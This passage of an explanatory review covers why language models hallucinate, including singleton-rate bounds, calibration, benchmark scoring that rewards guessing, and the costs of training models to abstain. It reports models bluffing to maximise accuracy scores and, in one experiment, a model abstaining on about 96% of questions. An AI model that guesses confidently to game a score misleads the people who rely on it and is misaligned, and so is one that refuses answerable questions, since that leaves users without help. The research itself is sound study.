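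If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, then about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If it answers, it can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Theorem 3 makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number for any question. N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. For birthdays, 2/min|E_c| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive it as 6 ln(300N)/√N and round 6 ln 300, which is about 34.2, up to 35.

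With a singleton rate of 20% and δ equal to zero, the theorem gives these minimum error rates:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The rule of thumb that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination is therefore only approximate, and the theorem guarantees it only for very large data sets. The guarantees are weak for small data sets mostly because the proof uses conservative bounds. Even with a small data set, a model that memorized everything it saw and guessed the rest would still be wrong about 20% of the time.

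Kalai and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind to show that the minimum can't be much higher. Their algorithm memorizes every answer in the data. On any other question, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate false statements. Suppose the writers of that text abstain on 30% of questions about obscure people's birthdays. A calibrated model will abstain on about 30% of the birthday questions it can't answer and guess on the other 70%. It has learned how often the writers abstain, which has little to do with whether the model itself knows the answer.

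Collecting more text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the data set grows. The minutes of a town meeting, for example, may contain facts that appear nowhere else. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

### Capitals, references and letters

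Country capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is practically zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then also practically zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

Invented references, which have been among the best-known hallucinations, fit the theory less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and libraries and search engines index them, so few should appear only once in the training text. Yet when OpenAI researchers asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. This doesn't contradict the bound, which sets only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, even one built from the same training text. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't explain these errors.

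Language models can miscount letters even though a simple rule settles every case, so missing facts don't explain the error. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters don't reach it separately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Since the two models probably had similar training data, V3's error seems to come from how it handled the task.

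Theorem 1 covers such cases too, because a model that represents a problem badly also classifies badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only two options and each sentence is equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

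### How an assistant escapes the bound

The bound subtracts δ, so it constrains only models for which δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it searches for changes that reduce the model's loss, and Kalai and colleagues show that such a change is available whenever δ is not zero. For example, suppose texts in T make up 60% of the training distribution but 70% of the model's output. Making all of those texts slightly less probable and all the others slightly more probable would reduce the loss.

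An assistant has no such reason to match the training text. Suppose the text abstains on 10% of questions, and the assistant answers "I don't know" to all of them. That response is then the only one in T. It makes up 100% of the assistant's output but only 10% of the training text, so δ is 90%. The classifier rejects the right answers, which make up the other 90% of the training text, so err_iiv is 45%. Twice 45% minus 90% is zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors. OpenAI describes a more useful example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in this sense either.

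Losing this kind of calibration is less serious than it sounds, because an assistant can lose it and keep the ordinary kind described earlier. For example, an assistant could correctly assign its best guess at a birthday a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and therefore abstain. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, although its output would no longer match the training text. If 20% of the questions concern unseen birthdays, abstaining on all of them removes errors on almost 20% of questions and gives up correct guesses on only about 0.05%. The difficulty is in distinguishing birthdays that appeared in the training text from those that didn't.

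Being uncalibrated doesn't by itself reduce errors. A model that always gave the same wrong date would have a δ of 100% and would never be right. Das and Srivastava's theorem about new statements, described earlier, also applies to uncalibrated models.

Experiments that measure confidence in answers, rather than δ, support the claim that pretrained models are calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If seven answers in ten meant "Paris", they took the model's confidence in Paris to be 70%. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Reinforcement learning for instruction-following made calibration worse, and so did step-by-step reasoning.

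Kalai and Vempala point to a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4, and see it as a trade-off for hallucinating less. But post-training can also reduce calibration by making a model overconfident, so a loss of calibration doesn't show that the model has learned when to abstain. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with versions trained to follow instructions. That training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame for the remaining hallucinations on tests that reward guessing.

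### Testing the link between rare facts and hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. For a perfectly calibrated model, the theory requires a hallucination rate near 100% when the singleton rate is 100%. The lower observed rate is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

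They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to part of the training data. In bigram models trained on 5,000 facts, giving extra weight to 312 facts (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to every fact, because the proportions did not change.

Miao and Kearns repeated the test on four larger models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, using invented biographies with details such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer. In one run of the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the change, whereas in an ordinary run it kept improving slowly. They acknowledge this tradeoff between hallucination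 and accuracy.

The 40% figure may not carry over to chatbots. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to most chatbots, repeating biographies late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think the method works by concentrating a model's output on facts it has learned well. If so, it reduces errors partly by making the output less varied. They warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and they leave open whether repetition harms tasks such as arithmetic, where a model needs to learn a rule instead of memorizing examples.

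These experiments support the claim that singletons lead to hallucination when a model writes freely about arbitrary facts. They are much weaker evidence about large assistants, whose training data is far more varied and whose developers train them further after pretraining.

### Errors about facts the model knows

The proof of the singleton bound treats every fact in the training data as one the model could have memorized perfectly. Real models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its test. Many of the remaining errors were failures to recall stored facts, and letting a model think before answering corrected a substantial fraction of them.

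Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models can also recall the relevant facts and still misapply them. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one decisive detail that ruled out one of them. An example of the idea is a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. In separate questions, the researchers checked whether each model knew the decisive fact about each scientist. With little or no reasoning before the answer, the results were:

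| Model | Error rate | Error rate when both facts were known | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, most of the models made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. More reasoning also cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but it made little difference to GPT and left Gemini slightly worse.

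These rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the questions to mislead. Gemini helped write them, which makes its low rate hard to interpret. The models had to pick one of two names, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have abstained if they could. And a model that answers a separate question correctly may have guessed rather than known the answer. Still, a large share of every model's errors concerned facts it had just stated correctly, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone.

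Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training text override the decisive detail. Their evidence for this is weaker because they couldn't inspect the training data. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was more famous. They suggest the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular award or institution.

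This is consistent with the singleton bound, which sets a minimum error rate and allows for errors from other causes. Theorem 1 also covers misapplied facts, which it treats as failures of a poor model, but it doesn't predict how common they are. A model that has never seen a person's birthday loses almost nothing by abstaining to avoid hallucinating. But when a model misapplies a fact it has learned, abstaining means not answering a question it could have gotten right. Better reasoning could remove these errors and increase accuracy at the same time.

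Until then, misapplied facts may be the harder errors to catch. Hu and colleagues tested three methods that look for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers, on a small Llama model. Given one wrong answer and one right one, these methods rated the wrong one as more suspect only 53–58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model was often confident in the wrong name, so abstaining when uncertain would have prevented few of these errors.

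## Does the way models are scored teach them to guess?

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, yet models still guess afterward. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how researchers score models. Most tests report accuracy, which gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model does best by answering every question, as a student would on an exam graded the same way.

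### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. So a model scores better on average by answering whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so giving it scores better on average than "I don't know". They assume that there are finitely many plausible responses and that at least one of them, other than an abstention, would earn the point. The answers' probabilities of being right must then add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. If no answer would earn the point, as when a question asks for the date of a treaty that nobody signed, a guess only ties with an abstention.

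How much guessing raises a model's score depends on the type of question. On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer half the questions correctly scores 50% if it leaves the rest blank and about 62.5% if it guesses. If the questions are about strangers' birthdays, guessing adds almost nothing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess always raises the expected score on a multiple-choice question, whereas guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on multiple-choice tests, although picking the wrong letter is not much like inventing a fact.

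### The confidence threshold

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p).

The expected score for answering is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the confidence threshold, t. The table shows the expected score for answering when a model has a 60% or an 80% chance of being right.

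| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a penalty of 3, a model should give the 80% answer and withhold the 60% one. This works only if the model's confidence estimates are accurate. An overconfident model that rates its 60% answers at 80% will give them and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

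A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer gets 1 point, an abstention gets 0.75 and an error gets 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, as in the table's third row. Kalai and colleagues mostly use this version because they find it simpler to explain.

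The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in recognition systems, where a rejection means declining to classify an input. Exams have used it too, and OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That puts the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so students who could rule out even one option still gained on average by guessing.

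### What influential benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice science test GPQA, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Humanity's Last Exam also reports the calibration error of models' stated confidence, but its main score is accuracy.

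The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't meaningfully help the user get a 3 or 4, and fair replies with some problems, which may include hallucinations, get a 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply that contains a falsehood. Language models also help to grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct, which slightly increases the advantage of bluffing.

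The review covers only ten tests, and some give a model little opportunity to hallucinate. IFEval, for example, checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. "I don't know" is rarely a sensible reply to such an instruction, so giving it no credit hardly encourages a model to invent facts. The argument applies much better to tests of knowledge.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. They first asked the questions unchanged, then added a note that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

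| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring not stated** | | |
| Accuracy | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Overall error rate | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstentions | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Guessing declared free** | | |
| Accuracy | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Overall error rate | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Abstentions | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Without the note, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, by 13.9 to 12.9. With the note, GPT-5-mini answers almost everything and overtakes o4-mini on accuracy as well. It scored lower without the note because it abstained, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. Its guesses raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9.

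### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions include their scoring rules. They call a question that does this an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an error lose 3 and an abstention earn nothing, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Benchmark designers could run the same questions with several penalties, including zero, and see whether the model adjusts.

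One reason to state the penalty in the question is that no single penalty suits every question. A wrong guess at what PGGB stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could be dangerous. Horokh and Rizzo note that the stakes can differ even for the same fact, since a wrong birthday matters far more if a hospital needs it to confirm a patient's treatment. Developers would struggle to agree on a hidden penalty that reflected these differences. They can accept a fairly arbitrary penalty if the question states it, because the model then has the information it needs to respond well.

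OpenAI adds that a test forces a tradeoff when its instructions don't give the confidence threshold for answering. A model that often abstains scores better if the penalty for wrong answers is high, while one that often guesses scores better if the penalty is low. When the instructions include the threshold, one model can score best at every penalty level by changing how often it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues also want open rubrics in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests of hallucination, because a few special tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. In their experiment with four other models, a consistency check lowered accuracy under the usual scoring but improved the score when the question stated the rubric.

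The proposal assumes that models can act on a stated penalty, but the evidence is mixed. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty grew, until their average scores were strongly negative. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold rule to the models' reported confidence, so those reports contained useful information that the models' decisions to answer didn't reflect.

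Part of the disagreement may come from whether the rule is worded as a reward for abstaining or a penalty for errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which models responded far more to the reward, which is the wording Kalai and colleagues had used. However, they got similar results in a small check with penalties. The same review describes work in which models made better choices about when to answer if they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. An open rubric can reveal that a model doesn't adjust its answers to the stakes, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem.

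### From scores to behaviour

The proof shows which behaviour scores best, but it doesn't establish that benchmarks produce that behaviour. OpenAI writes in its article on the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers use scores to choose training data, algorithms and which models to release. If they look only at accuracy, a method that removes many errors and a few right answers will appear to make a model worse.

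This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues give no direct evidence of how developers make such choices. Their own example also shows that developers don't always favor the more accurate model, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA, presumably because it had other advantages. A convincing test would compare developers or periods that differed in little besides how models were scored, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

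The evidence is stronger when developers use the scoring rule as a training reward. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers quickly drove abstention to zero. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model that had rarely abstained did so on 55.2% of the questions in one set after training with a reward that also covered expressed uncertainty. These experiments show that training rewards can cause or prevent guessing, but not that public leaderboards do, because a developer can train a model with one rule and report its results with another.

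Scoring also can't be the original cause of hallucinations, since pretrained models already produce them. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't prevent every remaining error either. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer should still give it with a penalty of 9, so better scoring wouldn't prevent the confidently misapplied facts that Hu and colleagues found. The scoring incentive can explain why developers leave in guesses that a model could have recognized as guesses. Those guesses may be a large share of hallucinations, but no one has measured how large.

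### Real questions and real customers

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. When told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini look almost alike on SimpleQA. But a user who asked the same questions without mentioning scoring would have got wrong answers about 21% of the time from GPT-5-mini and about 77% from o4-mini. A model could follow every stated confidence threshold and still guess when none is stated.

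*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer from a supplied collection of documents. It deducts 4 points per error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. Unlike the tests Kalai and colleagues propose, it doesn't tell the systems this, because it aims to measure how they behave as customers receive them. OpenAI objects that students would call such a test unfair. But a company that sells an assistant for a particular purpose should have some idea of how serious errors are for that purpose, and could put a threshold in the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Tests with and without a stated rubric measure different things, and a buyer would want both results.

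Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstention also leaves out many of the ways people express doubt. "I would guess 24.8" falls between a flat assertion and a refusal. OpenAI gives the example of Adam Kalai's birthday, for which "sometime in autumn" would be true and more useful than "I don't know", though the question asked for a date.

Hedged answers are hard to score fairly. If graders ignore the hedge, expressing uncertainty accurately doesn't improve a model's score. If they count a hedged answer as right when it is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, a model can hedge every answer and never lose a point. OpenAI calls its own three categories (right, wrong and abstention) a "false trichotomy", but defends them as better than using only right and wrong.

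Customers may create a separate incentive to guess. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studied an AI assistant for policy and development research. Most participants welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work, and one said it was "half of the answer" they were looking for. But another said that if the assistant kept saying it, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

The participants were using the assistant for professional research, where an invented figure could embarrass them or do more serious harm. Casual users may be less patient with a chatbot that declines to answer. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to keep models guessing even after every benchmark had stopped rewarding guesses, and training on users' preferences could teach models to guess even without benchmarks.

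### How scoring has changed

Some widely watched scores now penalize errors. Anthropic reports a net score for its models, which in effect subtracts one point for each wrong answer. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, cites the guessing argument and reports a model's knowledge separately from how often it abstains when it can't give the right answer.

Since January 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis has included *AA-Omniscience* in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by general ability. Jackson and colleagues designed the test around the guessing argument. They tell models to answer only if confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't state the penalty for an error, so the rubric is only partly open.

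According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on *AA-Omniscience* and 5% to 100% minus the conditional hallucination rate, so a lower rate earns a higher score. The website already lists version 5.0.2, and both versions combine nine evaluations.

Models A and B, the invented pair from earlier, show the effect of the 5%. Out of 100 questions, A got 80 right and 15 wrong, and B got 50 right and 5 wrong. If the whole 15% went to accuracy, A would score 12 index points and B 7.5. Under the November weights, A scores 8 + 1.25 = 9.25 and B scores 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, so B, the more cautious model, moves slightly ahead. A guess now raises B's score on average only if it has more than about a 53% chance of being right.

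The formula can also lower a model's score when the model replaces an abstention with a right answer. If Model A learned the answer to one of the five questions on which it abstains, its accuracy would rise to 81%. But its total would fall from 9.25 to 9.15, because its 15 errors would be among 19 questions it failed to get right instead of 20. The net score avoids this problem, since it would rise from 65 to 66.

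Most of the Artificial Analysis index still uses the old scoring method. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the review, in January 2026, and GPQA in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version, HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index. HLE-Diamond still gives an abstention the same zero as an error. Several of the coding and science tests give credit only when the model's work passes every check.

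Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule in a legal benchmark it runs outside the index, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*. AI agents are given 120 tasks, such as reviewing the contracts in a company takeover and writing a report. Three language models grade the work against a detailed rubric, and any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Harvey, a legal AI company, had found in its studies that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. This is some evidence that customers who depend on accuracy don't simply favour confident answers.

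The check covers claims that contradict the case documents, cite them for something they don't contain, or have no basis in them. It doesn't cover mistakes about case law or statutes. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the rubric's criteria, the highest share among the top 15 entries, but averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scores 8.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, meets 93.8% of the criteria, averages 0.06 material hallucinations per task, and scores 15.0%.

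Even under this rule, abstaining doesn't always improve an agent's score. Work must meet every criterion to earn credit from a judge, so omitting a required claim scores zero, just as inventing one does. An agent that is unsure of a required claim therefore still does best on the main score by guessing, and the rule deters only invented claims that the task didn't require. Artificial Analysis also publishes a version of the score that forgives one or two missed criteria but no material hallucinations. On that version, an agent can omit a required claim and still earn credit for the task, but it would earn none if it made a false claim instead.

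## How much capability does abstaining cost?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model than for a large one. A small model that never learned Māori can decline every question in that language, while a model that knows a little Māori must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

A model that knows very little loses few right answers by abstaining. On an earlier leaderboard for the *AA-Omniscience* test, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest conditional hallucination rate, 1%, which means it abstained or answered in part on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. It has only about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so it can't know much about expert-level subjects and must have declined nearly every question. Claude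 Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard at 67%, could lose far more by declining too often. How much it would lose depends on how well it can separate the answers it knows from its guesses.

### Error against the share of questions answered

Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it withholds its least confident answers first, the share of its remaining answers that are wrong should fall as it withholds more. Researchers call this share risk, and they call the share of questions answered coverage. A curve of risk against coverage shows how many more questions the model must leave unanswered for each reduction in error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern version of the idea to a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener.

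The table gives two such curves for the invented model, one where its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and another where wrong answers are only more common at lower confidence.

| Questions answered | Perfect separation: share of answers wrong | Perfect separation: right answers lost | Imperfect separation: share of answers wrong | Imperfect separation: right answers lost |
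|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 90 | 22% | 0 | 24% | 2 |
| 80 | 12.5% | 0 | 20% | 6 |
| 70 | 0% | 0 | 16% | 11 |
| 50 | 0% | 20 | 8% | 24 |
| 20 | 0% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, it can avoid every error by abstaining on the other 30, without losing any right answers. With the imperfect separation in this example, it has to withhold 50 of the 70 right answers to avoid every error. If its confidence were useless, 30% of its answers would be wrong on average, however few it gave.

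When confidence doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, removing the last errors also loses many more right answers per error than removing the first. Withholding the ten least confident answers removes eight errors and loses two right answers. Going from 50 answers to 20 removes only four errors and loses 26 right answers.

Because of this tradeoff, a single score can't show which of two models abstains better. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. The first has the lower overall error rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against about 5%). But the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident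 about. A fair comparison has to be made with both models answering the same share of questions.

The way a developer measures confidence can greatly change how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two measures on science questions, using a small model, Qwen-7B. One was the average probability the model gave to the words of an answer, and the other came from asking the model to check the answer. With errors limited to 10% of its answers, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first measure and 46.3% using the second. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well mark it as correct when asked to check.

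### Abstaining when two answers disagree

Kalai and colleagues measured the cost of a simple abstention method on SimpleQA. A model answers each question twice, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tested the method on four leading models of the time, and published each model's accuracy and net score. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the overall error rate, so the results per 100 questions are roughly:

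| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check | Errors removed per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 3.3 |

The check made Gemini withhold about 29 more answers, of which 19 were wrong and 10 were right. If it had withheld 29 at random, about 8 would have been wrong and 21 right. Disagreement between two answers is therefore a useful but rough sign of error. The check also misses 9 errors, because it can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

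Abstaining is worthwhile for Gemini if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is a quarter.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. When the rule was equivalent to deducting one point per error, the check raised the scores of all four models, including Gemini's from 46 to 55 and GPT-5's from 18 to 30. When the rule gave no reason to abstain, they replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, which raised accuracy by one or two points. Stating the rule therefore let the system abstain only when the score rewarded it, but didn't eliminate the loss of capability from abstaining.

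Claude's ordinary caution also lowered its score. It got 37% of the questions right when the scoring wasn't stated, leaving about a third unanswered, and 46% when told to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini gained less from guessing in the test described earlier, where about 9% of its extra answers were right. Both models gave more right answers as soon as the instructions changed, so abstaining had not removed their ability to answer some of the questions they had skipped.

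At higher penalties, the models answered too often. When the penalty for an error was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds abstention into the training reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions score higher and become more likely. If it also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest. In the same paper, training with a two-valued reward, which gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, soon eliminated abstentions.

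They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on one set of factual questions and tested them on four, both with and without retrieved documents. The averages per 100 questions were:

| | Llama, no documents | Llama, with documents | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 32.1 right, 53.1 wrong | 37.7 right, 54.1 wrong | 22.7 right, 61.4 wrong | 38.6 right, 46.5 wrong |
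| **Two-valued reward** | 36.7 right, 63.3 wrong | 52.2 right, 47.7 wrong | 28.6 right, 70.6 wrong | 47.9 right, 50.1 wrong |
| **Three-valued reward** | 31.0 right, 20.5 wrong | 44.4 right, 18.8 wrong | 18.6 right, 12.9 wrong | 37.6 right, 14.6 wrong |

Learning to abstain through the three-valued reward led to between 5.7 and 10.3 fewer right answers per 100 questions than training with the two-valued reward, and between 28.9 and 57.7 fewer wrong ones. For most purposes, the reduction in wrong answers is worth the loss of right ones. The loss looks close to zero when the comparison is with the untrained models, and Llama with documents even gained 6.7 right answers. But the two-valued reward is the better comparison, because a developer who can train a model with one reward could have used the other.

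Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on one of the four tests. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost 1.1 right answers. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 errors and lost 6.1 right answers, so the model lost more right answers for each error it avoided, as in the invented example. Training failed when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based grader. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right.

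A harsher penalty for errors can make a model abstain mostly on questions that another model could answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different error penalties and tested them on competition mathematics. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on about a third of the problems, and a model trained with no penalty solved 75.2% of those. Per 100 problems, abstaining therefore gave up about 25 right answers to avoid about 8 wrong ones. Abstaining is still the better choice if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

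Zhang and colleagues questioned whether such training teaches a model when to abstain. They compared TruthRL with the same models before training, withholding the original models' least confident answers until both versions answered the same number of questions. When they measured confidence by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. The original models had also been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because training had improved its answers.

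They then trained models only to answer correctly and used a separate classifier to withhold doubtful answers based on the model's internal activity. At equal answer rates, this method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The models were all small, and the margin is too narrow to settle which method is better. A clear advantage of a separate classifier is that a developer can adjust its threshold for each use. Retraining TruthRL with different abstention rewards changed its answer rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, although Wei and colleagues had seen a larger effect.

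### Avoiding errors by saying less

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving things out, without saying "I don't know". In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, rewarding a long answer only if every claim in it was supported. Each additional claim was therefore another chance to lose the reward. They added a penalty for uninformative answers, but the answers still became shorter.

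They report the number of claims per answer and the share that were true, from which the number of true and false claims follows. For Qwen3-4B, in the version that also summarized its reasoning, the averages per answer were:

| Test | True claims before | True claims after | False or unsupported claims before | False or unsupported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
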